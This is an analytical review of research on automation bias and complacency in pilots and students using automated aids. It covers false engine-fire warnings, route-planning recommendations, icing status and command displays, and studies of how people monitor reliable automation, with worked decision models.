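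The two groups also differed in how much they had to read. A student reading a message in the top left of the screen is not looking at the gauges below it. Alberdi and colleagues warn that an aid's prompts can take up time and attention in this way, so that people search less thoroughly even when they don't rely on the aid. This probably contributed little here, because the messages were meant to save students from searching and the aided students neither tracked worse nor found the task harder. Still, the experiment does not separate this effect from reliance on the aid. A group that received equally frequent but irrelevant messages would have helped.

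Alberdi and colleagues mention that an aid can also cause omissions by making people less cautious about what they see. A clinician who sees a moderately suspicious shadow might normally recall the patient, but decide not to when the computer leaves the shadow unmarked. This is unlikely to explain the students' misses, since a pointer is either in the red zone or not and the students knew that the gauges were always right. Most likely, the students searched the gauges less, though some may also have seen a pointer in the red and waited too long for the aid to confirm it.

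The unaided group provides weaker evidence about wrong directives because it received none, so the 65% has no direct comparison. However, unaided students got only 18% of ordinary events wrong, including those they missed entirely. Even if they had made every one of those errors by pressing the button a faulty aid would have recommended, about 47 percentage points would still be due to the directives. So the directives almost certainly caused most of the wrong actions, though again a mistaken human colleague might have caused just as many.

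### What a sample of students leaves open

The students took part for course credit, practiced for about ten minutes and had nothing at stake, so they may have been unusually willing to rely on the computer.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that a lack of incentive to review the advice may explain a large part of automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers do best by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This explanation is only a plausible suspicion, because the studies are few, differ in many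 other ways, and tested AI recommendations rather than cockpit alarms.

A lack of incentive cannot fully explain Skitka's result, because the unaided students had no more to gain and still caught 97% of the events. But it could have widened the gap between the groups. Aided students could save effort by leaving the gauges to the aid and still do well on most events, whereas unaided students had no easy way to save effort without obviously failing. With something at stake, the aided students might have checked the gauges more, while the unaided students had little room to improve.

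An experiment with medical students, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, comes somewhat closer to professional work. In it, 120 students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine patient scenarios, some with correct computer alerts, some with incorrect ones and some with no computer support. Students missed 38% to 47% fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with no support, depending on the scenario's difficulty and whether it was interrupted. With incorrect support, they missed 25% to 33% more. They accepted 52% to 66% of false alerts.

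This is the same pattern of help and harm as in Skitka's experiment, but in people who were using their own training. Correct support made a bigger difference here than incorrect support did. The reverse was true with the gauges, where each failure lowered performance about four times as much as each correct message raised it. A likely reason is that the two groups differed in how well they did without an aid. If the figures are percentage points, the unsupported medical students must have missed at least 38% to 47% of the errors, since an aid cannot remove more misses than there are, so an aid could help them a lot. Skitka's unaided students noticed nearly everything, which left few misses for the aid to prevent and many chances for it to cause new ones. Her experiment may therefore understate the value of an aid in work where people often miss things.

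Expertise does not seem to give complete protection. A review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that automation-induced complacency affects both naive and expert participants and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. The joystick task created this competition, and so does flying an approach while talking to air traffic control.

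But experience could make pilots either more or less likely to cross-check an automated aid. They are trained to do it, but after years with aids that almost never fail, they may stop bothering. The student experiment cannot show which influence is stronger, so researchers had to stage the failures for working airline pilots.

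## Do experienced airline pilots make the same errors?

Airline pilots have made both omission and commission errors in simulators. In the best-known case, almost all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message. How much the automation contributed to these errors is less clear, because no pilots flew the same flights without it.

In a 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots who were already qualified on glass cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation sometimes did not announce an event, which the pilots could then miss, and was sometimes wrong, so they could err by following it. The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect.

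The simulation was more realistic than the students' four-part screen, but it was still a part-task simulation. The pilots also seem to have flown alone, since Skitka lists the experiment among studies of people making decisions alone. On a real airliner, each would have had a colleague to consult before touching the engine controls.

### The false engine fire

Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the EICAS, the screen that alerts the crew to faults. During the flight, the EICAS reported an engine fire that did not exist, and none of the other indicators supported the message. According to Aviation Today, which does not give a count, "virtually all the pilots" shut down an engine anyway.

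Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the pilots knew that other evidence existed and had been reminded of it shortly before they needed it. If anything, the reminder should have made them more likely to check than on an ordinary working day.

In a questionnaire after the flights, the same pilots wrote that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their actions therefore did not meet their own standard or the researchers'.

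This contradiction is less serious than it seems. The pilots answered without time pressure, after a briefing that had stressed the other indicators, and asking whether one message is sufficient tends to prompt people to say no. They may have been describing good practice in general, without thinking about what they had just done. Many may also have believed they had followed the rule, because they remembered seeing the other signs.

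### Remembering signs that were not there

When pilots explained why they had shut down the engine, they tended to cite several indicators they "remembered" as confirming the fire, but none of these had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". She does not say there what share of the pilots did this. She reports that the same thing happened in a second experiment, published in 2001, so it was probably not limited to one group.

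Mosier interprets the false memories as a sign that pilots see what they expect to see. A pilot who reads "engine fire" expects other indications of a fire and fills them in. On this interpretation, the pilot already falsely believes the message has been confirmed when reaching for the controls, so an instruction to confirm messages would not help much.

But the memories could also have formed later. A pilot who shut down the engine within seconds, and then had to explain why, might have reconstructed a sensible decision from knowledge of what a fire normally looks like. The researchers' reminder may have contributed, because it gave every pilot a list of fire indicators shortly before the flight, and people can confuse what they were told with what they saw. Interviews after the flight cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would have been more informative to record where the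 pilots looked, or to stop the simulation at shutdown and ask what they could see.

Whichever explanation is right, the finding is a problem for research that relies on pilots' own accounts. Mosier cites a study of incident reports that she and Jacobson published in 2004. Pilots dealing with other aircraft in good visibility tended to describe reacting quickly to what they saw, while those dealing with faulty equipment were more likely to describe cross-checking the indicators before diagnosing the problem. This seems to contradict the engine fire result, where hardly anyone's decision reflected the other indicators. Pilots may well be more careful in service than in a simulator, but a pilot who sincerely misremembered seeing other indicators confirm a false fire warning would also report having cross-checked them.

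### Was it wrong to shut down the engine?

An engine fire is one of the few emergencies in which a pilot has good reason to act fast. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, but an uncontrolled fire can destroy it. Shutting down a healthy engine is therefore usually a less serious mistake than ignoring a real fire. Some fire detectors also have a built-in check against false alarms, so a pilot who believes a fire warning will usually be right.

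A simple calculation shows how far this defence goes. Let *p* be the probability that the fire is real, *F* the harm from leaving a burning engine running and *S* the harm from shutting down a healthy one. If those are the only two choices, the pilot should shut down the engine when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Suppose, for illustration, that a fire message is right ten times for every time it is wrong. Given the message alone, *p* is about 91%, and shutting down is correct unless *S* is more than ten times as large as *F*. Now suppose the pilot finds that the other five indicators are all normal. If all five would be normal in only one in 50 real fires but in nearly every case of a false message, the odds change from 10 to 1 for a fire to 5 to 1 against, and *p* drops to about 17%. Shutting down is then correct only if *F* is more than five times as large as *S*.

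On these numbers, a careful pilot could check everything, conclude that there is probably no fire and still reasonably shut down the engine, so the shutdown alone is weak evidence of automation bias. The stronger evidence is that the pilots themselves thought leaving the engine running would be safer, and that they justified the shutdown with signs that did not exist rather than saying they had weighed the risk and chosen caution.

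The calculation also leaves out a third choice, pulling back the throttle to see whether the warning stops, which is the US Navy's test for an air leak. Checking the indicators is a small burden compared with either mistake, so the main criticism of the pilots is that they appear to have acted without an effective check.

Airline procedure may encourage this. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a study of how well airline pilots perform memorized emergency steps, suggests that requiring pilots to act from memory can make them less accurate. The pilots said the requirement implies urgency, and people lose accuracy as they speed up. The study also cites research in which people under stress considered alternatives less effectively and used less of the available data. Its evidence about urgency comes from discussions with pilots, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the conclusion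 from the electronic checklist experiment that performing steps from memory discourages crews from gathering information.

The evidence about time pressure is firmer. Mosier describes an experiment that she and four colleagues published in 2007, in which pilots diagnosed problems in an automated cockpit where indicators sometimes contradicted each other. When they did, pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When pilots had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory indicators made the effect of time pressure worse.

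This suggests that airline pilots are able and willing to cross-check but stop when they feel rushed. The false fire combined an urgent message with indicators that contradicted it. The same pilots might have handled a false message about a slow oil leak much better. The fire is the best-documented event in the 1998 experiment, but its near-unanimous result is probably close to the worst case and isn't a good estimate of how often pilots follow false messages in general.

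### What a group without automation would have shown

Mosier and colleagues wrote in 1996 that automated aids often short-circuit the way "even very experienced decision makers" have traditionally handled tasks. The experiment could not test this claim because it had no group of pilots who flew the same trips without the automation.

The gap is most serious for omission errors, because a pilot with only gauges might have missed some of the same events. The research team knew about this weakness. Skitka calls the idea that automation makes people less vigilant a "working assumption" of the team's research, and says that the team ran the student experiment, with its unaided group, to test it. The assumption held for the students, but applying it to pilots means assuming that they would also have caught nearly everything without the aid. That is doubtful, because a pilot flying an airliner has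 far more to watch than the students' four gauges and a map.

For the false fire, the researchers could have given a second group of pilots a false light and bell without the text message. If nearly all of those pilots had also shut down the engine, the cause would have been fire warnings in general and not the newer automation. Skitka argues that commission errors can logically occur only when there is an aid, since without one there is no wrong directive to follow. That is true of the student task, but a traditional cockpit also has a fire light and a bell that can give false warnings.

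The electronic checklist experiment at NASA comes closest to such a comparison. Only six of its twelve crews shut down an engine, so airline pilots do not always act on a fire warning. But each crew had two pilots, a warning that soon stopped, and two weakened engines, which gave them a strong reason to keep the remaining thrust. Attributing the difference to any one of these conditions would be unwise.

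The pilots and the students are also hard to compare. Students followed 65% of the wrong directives and virtually all the pilots followed the fire message, but the students' figure is an average over six events with nothing at stake, while the pilots' comes from one emergency in which hesitating could be fatal if the message was true. Professional training did not prevent the error, but these results cannot show whether it made the error more or less likely.

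### Does experience help?

Mosier thinks experience can work against a pilot in an automated cockpit. Her argument depends on a distinction between two ways a judgement can be good. A judgement has correspondence if it matches the world, such as a correct estimate of the distance to a runway. It has coherence if it is consistent with all the relevant information, such as a diagnosis that agrees with every engine gauge.

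For most of aviation's history, pilots mainly needed correspondence, meaning judgments that match the outside world, and experience taught them to make these judgments by intuition. A novice calculates when to begin a descent, while an experienced pilot may look out of the window and recognise that the moment looks right. Mosier argues that relying on intuition fails in a glass cockpit. The displays are precise and usually correct, but the meaning of a number can depend on the system's mode, and the pilot has to compare the displays step by step to check that they are consistent. Designers add to the problem by presenting data as pictures, which encourage pilots to form a quick impression.

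Her clearest example is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the setting "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountain. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would lose only about 850 feet per minute, so the real descent was nearly four times as fast. The two settings look much alike, and only a pilot who checked the number against the mode would have seen the difference.

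The example supports the claim that a quick look is not enough, but it doesn't show that experienced pilots rely on quick looks more than others do. The false memories don't show this either, though Mosier offers them as an illustration of how experience misleads. Her explanation is plausible, since a person must know what a fire looks like to imagine the missing signs. But everyone who flew the 1998 trips was already a qualified glass-cockpit pilot. To show that experience was the cause, the researchers would have needed to find that novices who knew the same five indicators had fewer false memories.

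Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work on patient safety, describes the evidence on how experience affects automation bias as conflicting. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency among experts, which suggests that experience does not remove the problem, but not that experience makes it worse.

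Part of the conflict may arise because "experience" covers several skills. Inside Science reported on a later simulator experiment in which a team led by Casner gave 16 airline pilots simple failures of the airspeed indicator, altimeter and heading indicator. The pilots were fairly good at noticing that something was wrong, but not so good at working out what it was. Hansman, a researcher who commented on the study, considered 16 pilots a reasonable number because realistic simulator experiments are expensive, though a sample that small gives only a rough idea of how common a weakness is.

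The false fire message was designed to attract attention, so the pilots mainly had to investigate it, which was the skill that Casner's pilots lacked. Casner said that pilots do not really learn how to plan such an investigation. Years of airline service might not teach it either, because instruments and warnings are so seldom wrong that pilots get little practice at working out which one is.

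## Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

Wrong advice was much worse than none in a simulator experiment on in-flight icing. Pilots stalled the aircraft 89% of the time when an aid misinformed them, compared with 30% when they had no aid. An earlier experiment on route planning also suggests that wrong advice is worse than none, though less strongly. Both experiments included a group of pilots who faced the same problem without a recommendation, unlike the experiment with the false engine fire.

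### Three versions of a planning tool

Airline crews often must change route after takeoff because of storms, traffic or a medical emergency. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this task to 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave everyone the same four cases in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked.

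Every version ran on a desktop computer with two screens. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the planned route and the weather, both current and forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the time, fuel and turbulence for each leg of a route. In the simplest version, pilots sketched a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel. In the second version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The third version had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. The researchers told pilots using this version that they could accept the proposal, keep the original route or make their own.

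The pilots who could only sketch therefore had a good deal of computer help but no recommendation, so the experiment tests the effect of a recommendation rather than of having a computer.

### A route between two thunderstorms

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer automatically proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A western route was the better choice, despite moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end.

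The eastern proposal was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Its seemingly cautious limits contributed by ruling out any turbulence or rain, which led the program to choose the gap between the storms. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it found the western route instead. The researchers built the case from real weather data and included it because they knew the proposal would be poor.

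The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version chose the computer's route. In the second and fourth cases, the number also includes pilots who chose similar routes on the same side of the storm.

| Case | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer's route reasonable, but close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Computer's route the most efficient | 6 | 9 | 10 |
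| 3. Computer's route poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Computer's route efficient, with some risk from a storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design in the same experiment "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. This is accurate, but the comparison is between four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Even with twice as many pilots and the same percentages, the p-value would have been about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

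The first case is stronger evidence that the computer's proposal affected how pilots planned. On a flight from near Portland to the Chicago area, every pilot went north of a storm. Most of those who could get a route from the computer accepted it, and it turned back towards the destination close to the storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their routes, only two chose that route, while six of the ten gave the storm more room. The difference between the three groups was significant (p < 0.004).

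Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to what pilots did at the point where the shorter route turned south. Pilots who sketched had to choose the next leg there, so they zoomed in, saw how close it came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map, where it seemed fine. None of the routes in this case was dangerous, so nobody made an error, but the same failure to question the forecast made the computer's route dangerous in the third case.

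The researchers had made the same omission. They had predicted that pilots given an automatic proposal would think less about forecast uncertainty, but had not noticed that this prediction applied to the first case.

### Exploring more and still choosing badly

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, including at least three of the four who took the automatic eastern route. Five of the pilots who sketched routes and three of those who could request one did the same. The pilots with the automatic proposal also looked at the weather radar as often as the others did.

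Several of them made mistakes in comparing the routes. They saw the eastern proposal, worked out a western alternative and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence. Since they thought of no other route, they went back to the proposal without considering what might happen if the two storms grew. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

This fits poorly with the idea of automation bias as a shortcut. These pilots searched, but they fell back on the proposal when an alternative had a flaw. For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer. If a designer's only goal were to get pilots to explore more, this group would have met it.

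Pilots who planned without a proposal could also plan badly. One pilot who sketched also ended up on the eastern route because he chose his route one point at a time and never compared the two directions. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

The order of the cases may have made the proposal more persuasive. By the third case, the computer had given the pilots two good routes, and nearly all of them had accepted both. Every pilot had the cases in this order, so the effect of these early successes is unknown. Pilots might also have examined the gap between the thunderstorms more carefully on a real flight with passengers aboard.

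### What the pilots lost without a recommendation

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, the automatic recommendation helped. A line of thunderstorms blocked the route, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. A southern detour still looked attractive because the smaller storm was at that end. All ten pilots who received the recommendation went north. Of the ten who sketched a route, four went south, and three of the ten never opened the wind display. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

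Compared with sketching alone, the automatic proposal prevented four inferior choices when its recommendation was good and added three when it was poor. The added choices were more serious, because a pilot who went east in the third case flew between two severe storms, while one who went south in the second wasted some fuel. The automatic proposal would be worth having only if an airline met the second kind of situation far more often than the third, or if the designers could make the proposal safer.

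The fourth case suggests that pilots resist a recommendation more when they have their own view. The computer's route between Albuquerque and New Orleans broke the common rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm, but it saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots preferred a southern route that kept them further from the storm. Seven pilots with the automatic proposal took the computer's route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference far too small to mean much.

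Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They also suggested that it warn about, or withhold, any route too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and warned that pilots might then consider only the routes shown and miss a better one.

### Two kinds of ice

Icing is a harder version of the problem because the pilot has little time and the right response to one kind of icing is wrong for another. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Ice makes it stall at a shallower angle. The pilot recovers by pushing the controls forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the wing's angle to the air.

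The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, pushes down instead of up. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* explains that an aircraft's weight usually acts ahead of the wing's lift, which tips the nose down, and that the tailplane's push balances this. Lowering the flaps for landing increases the tipping force and brings the tailplane close to its limit. If ice then makes the tailplane stall, the tail rises and the nose drops. The pilot has to pull back to restore the downward push. Pushing forward, the correct response to a wing stall, makes things worse.

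ATPMBA (2003), a contributor to a pilots' forum, asked how a pilot would know whether the wing or the tail had stalled, since the nose drops in both cases. Speed is not a dependable clue. AOPA, an American pilots' association, quotes someone involved in icing tests who found that the tail can stall at a speed only three or four knots above the wing's stall speed.

Pilots also cannot rely on seeing the ice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Only about 6% of the pilots who received the survey replied, but visual detection is weak whatever the exact figure, because pilots often cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit and may not see much of the wing at night.

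### Telling pilots what is happening or what to do

The survey was part of a project to design an aid that would detect ice by its effect on how the aircraft flies. The aid could use a status display, which shows where the ice is, such as on the wing or the tailplane, and leaves the pilot to decide how to respond. A command display would instead show the pilot what to do.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these displays in a simulator that moved and shook like an aircraft with ice on it. Nine commercial pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

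Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, report how often pilots stalled:

| | Share of cases ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Aid right | 18.08% |
| Aid wrong | 88.89% |

The last two rows combine the two displays. A correct message reduced stalls by about 12 percentage points and a wrong one increased them by about 59, so the harm from a wrong message was roughly five times the benefit of a correct one. The ratio was about four among Skitka's students, perhaps again because people already did reasonably well without the aid.

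If the three percentages come from comparable approaches, they also show whether the aid as a whole was worth having. An aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to a stall in

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% ≈ 39%

of cases, compared with 30% without it. The aided pilots would have done better to switch it off. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls at all, assuming that pilots responded to each message as they did here.

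These percentages are rough estimates because they come from only 27 pilots who each flew many approaches, and one pilot's approaches are not independent of each other. An aid that is wrong three times in ten is also wrong far more often than any airline would accept. Still, 89% is so far above 30% that the small sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference. There is also a physical reason for it, since a pilot who believes a wrong message about the location of the ice makes the control movement that deepens the stall.

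### Does a status display do less harm?

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information from either the status display or the command display reduced pilots' performance below that of pilots with no aid. The drop was particularly large with commands, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that a status display is the safer choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

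The two displays probably did unequal harm because pilots can check a diagnosis more easily than an instruction. The ice has only two possible locations, each with its own response, so a pilot who reads "tailplane" and believes it will do the same as one who follows an instruction to pull back. However, the pilot can compare the message about the tailplane directly with the shaking of the controls or the airframe, whereas checking the instruction requires first working out the diagnosis behind it. This explanation fits the result on unfamiliar conditions, since pilots who do not recognise the symptoms have nothing to compare the message with. But Sarter and Schroeder measured how well pilots handled the ice, so their results do not show how the pilots reasoned.

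When the aid is right, a status display takes longer to act on than a command because, as Bragg and colleagues point out, the pilot must still get from the diagnosis to an action. They therefore recommend commands for urgent problems, even if that sometimes risks a wrong action, and status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious.

This advice does not settle the case that prompted it. A stall near the ground is extremely urgent, and the wrong response to it is extremely serious, so both halves of the recommendation apply. The choice then depends on numbers. Let *f* be the share of messages that are wrong, *a* the reduction in stalls from using a command instead of a status display when the aid is right, and *b* the increase when it is wrong. The command display is better only if

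*a* × (1 − *f*) > *b* × *f*

Suppose, for illustration, that commands prevent 2 more stalls in every 100 correct messages and cause 20 more in every 100 wrong ones. Commands would be better only if the aid was wrong less than about 9% of the time. For commands to break even at the experiment's 30% error rate, the advantage of a correct command would have to be at least 43% as large as the disadvantage of a wrong one.

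The formula also shows that Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is too strict. If correct commands have any advantage over the status display, a command display becomes the better choice at some level of reliability below 100%. If they have none, the status display is at least as good at every level. The combined stall percentages don't show whether correct commands have an advantage, and the answer could differ between a pilot with 30 seconds and a pilot with three.

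The project's later cockpit design combines a status display, a trend display, commands, and a continuously updated indication of the aid's reliability. The continuous updating is useful because the pilot cannot tell from an overall figure, such as 70% accuracy, whether the aid is correct at a given moment.

### Recommendations from AI systems

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) revisits Wiener and Curry's question of whether a computer should recommend a diversion airport, this time for an AI system. It compares recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots follow the situation during the flight so they can form their own options.

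Recommendations significantly limited pilots' thinking about factors on which the system had no information. This closely resembles the thunderstorm case 30 years earlier, when the program ignored uncertainty in the forecast and many pilots stopped considering it too. The recommendations also helped less than one might expect. They drew attention to good airports, but having to review them cancelled out the gain.

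Recommendations were useful to pilots who already favoured an airport, because a recommendation could confirm their choice or, if it differed, prompt them to reconsider. This suggests that the timing of advice matters as well as its form, and that a designer might have pilots choose before they see the computer's answer.

The route-planning experiment suggests that a chance to think first may not be enough unless the pilot has to commit to an answer. Pilots with the second version of the tool could study the weather for as long as they liked before asking for a route, but three of the ten chose the eastern one. At least one pilot in this group looked at the weather only briefly before asking, although he later rejected the eastern route. Making pilots commit to an answer first would take time, which a crew choosing an airport usually has and a pilot in a stall does not.

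Continuous support worked while the flight developed gradually, but when an abnormal situation interrupted normal flight, pilots tended to go back to reasoning backwards from the recommendation instead of thinking ahead. They therefore tended to lose the habit that was supposed to protect them from a bad recommendation in emergencies, when they are most likely to need a diversion aid. *Beyond Recommendations* concludes that designers will need additional measures to keep pilots thinking ahead when a recommendation appears.

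## When do people stop watching a system that usually works?

People tend to stop watching a system when it has behaved consistently for about 20 minutes and other work competes for their attention. Researchers disagree about whether this is a lapse or a sensible way to use limited attention. In data from airline pilots, some of what looks like inattention may be lost skill.

### An engine monitor with a steady failure rate

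Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the first of two experiments, participants simultaneously tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel supply and supervised an automated routine that monitored the engines for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

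The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at about 88% for one group and only a little over half for another. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants using automation with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those using automation with changing reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of using the automation.

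The number of failures cannot explain the gap, because a routine that spends half its time at each level detects roughly 70% of malfunctions overall, which is between the two constant levels. The constant group also included people whose routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions, and who therefore had good reason to watch it. Whether the routine's reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was. One possible reason is that people form an impression of a machine early on and revise it only when its behaviour changes.

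In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engines, and they caught nearly all of the routine's failures whether or not its reliability was constant.

People with nothing else to do saw the failures, so the failures were not too hard to see. People with changing reliability did the same three tasks and caught 82%, so the workload was manageable. Participants did badly only when reliability was constant and they had other tasks to do, which suggests that they moved their attention to those tasks. A neglected tracking task goes wrong immediately and visibly, whereas the engines usually seem to run well unattended. This shift in attention is still an inference from missed malfunctions.

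A later experiment makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same three tasks over three sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants took back engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had been monitoring poorly did. All groups had caught few of the automation's failures before then, but the groups with a manual period caught significantly more afterwards.

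The participants had not lost their ability to monitor, since fatigue should have made them worse at it over that time. The ten minutes may have refreshed their idea of what a malfunction looks like or reminded them that malfunctions happen.

### An aid that fails only once

A reader could object that the 1993 experiment may only show how people treat a bad aid, since no airline would install an engine monitor that missed even one malfunction in eight.

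In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once. People who also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel were worse at catching that failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves. More of them caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. People who had only the engine display to watch did equally well early and late.

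People who did only a simple visual watching task, with no flying, showed the same decline over time, so ordinary loss of vigilance probably accounts for some of the effect. However, people who watched only the engine display did not get worse, perhaps because a display with several moving gauges holds attention better than a nearly featureless one.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used more realistic conditions in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, with a single automation failure to catch over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and did worst on the displays that took the most thought to interpret.

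If monitoring gets worse over three sessions, short experiments could well underestimate the problem among airline pilots, who spend thousands of hours with their aids. But the decline might level off after a few hours, so extending the trend over a career would be a guess.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two studies so similar to those already described that they are probably the same ones and should not count as a separate replication. The dissertation adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. Trust may have made them careless, but, as with Skitka's students, people who miss an aid's failures also have less reason to distrust it.

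Parasuraman and colleagues found that an aid with steady reliability harmed monitoring even when that reliability was low, but Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability increased. Both could be right if monitoring depends on how predictable an aid seems. A nearly perfect aid is predictable almost by definition, and people can also get used to one that fails at a steady rate.

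People can monitor a more reliable aid less closely without having more accidents. As an invented example, suppose that people miss 20% of the failures of an aid that detects half of all malfunctions, 60% of the failures of one that detects 80%, and every failure of one that detects 99%. Out of 1,000 malfunctions, both the aid and the person would miss 100 with the first aid, 120 with the second and 10 with the third. Wiener and Curry could therefore have been right to suspect moderately reliable systems most, even though people watch very reliable ones least.

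### An experiment that did not find the effect

In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone of the FAA looked for complacency and found little evidence of it. Their participants monitored a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, some with a computer aid that pointed out potential conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Participants with the aid caught the conflicts about as reliably as those without it.

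Thackray and Touchstone probably found no complacency because their participants had only one task. The 1993 experiment also found none when participants had a single task, so the two results agree. However, the automation failed only twice per participant, so Thackray and Touchstone could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The later work supports the original finding, with some limits. Poor monitoring under constant automation recurred in the 1996 experiments, but these came from Parasuraman's own group and used the same simulated tasks. Bailey and Scerbo's studies are more independent and support the same conclusion. Their participants also flew by hand while monitoring displays, so the evidence is strongest for that combination of tasks. It is weaker for a pilot on a long cruise with the autopilot on, whose problem may instead be having too little to do.

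### Could it be right not to look?

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000, that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Looking at a reliable system takes attention from something else, so a sensible person checks it only occasionally and will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often a person ought to check, and then show that the person checked less often.

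A small model illustrates the point. Suppose that an aid fails silently at a rate of *r* failures a minute, that each look at the gauge costs *c* in lost attention to other work, and that every minute a failure goes unnoticed costs *h*. A person who looks every *T* minutes notices a failure on average *T*/2 minutes after it begins. The total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + *r* × *h* × *T*/2

which is lowest when

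*T* = √(2*c* / (*r* × *h*))

Suppose each look carries a penalty of 1 unit, each minute of delay in noticing a failure carries a penalty of 12 units, and the aid fails once in ten hours, or 600 minutes. The best interval between looks is then √(2 × 600/12), or 10 minutes, and the total penalty is 12 units an hour. Looking twice as often or half as often would raise it to 15 units an hour.

Suppose an experimenter gives this person one minute to respond to a failure. If the person looks every ten minutes, they will catch about one failure in ten, and the experimenter will record a 90% miss rate even though the person's checking is already optimal.

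The best interval between checks also changes more slowly than the failure rate. If the aid becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval grows only tenfold, from 10 minutes to 100. If each minute of delay also does 100 times as much harm, the best interval returns to 10 minutes, so how often to look depends on the harm from delay as well as on reliability.

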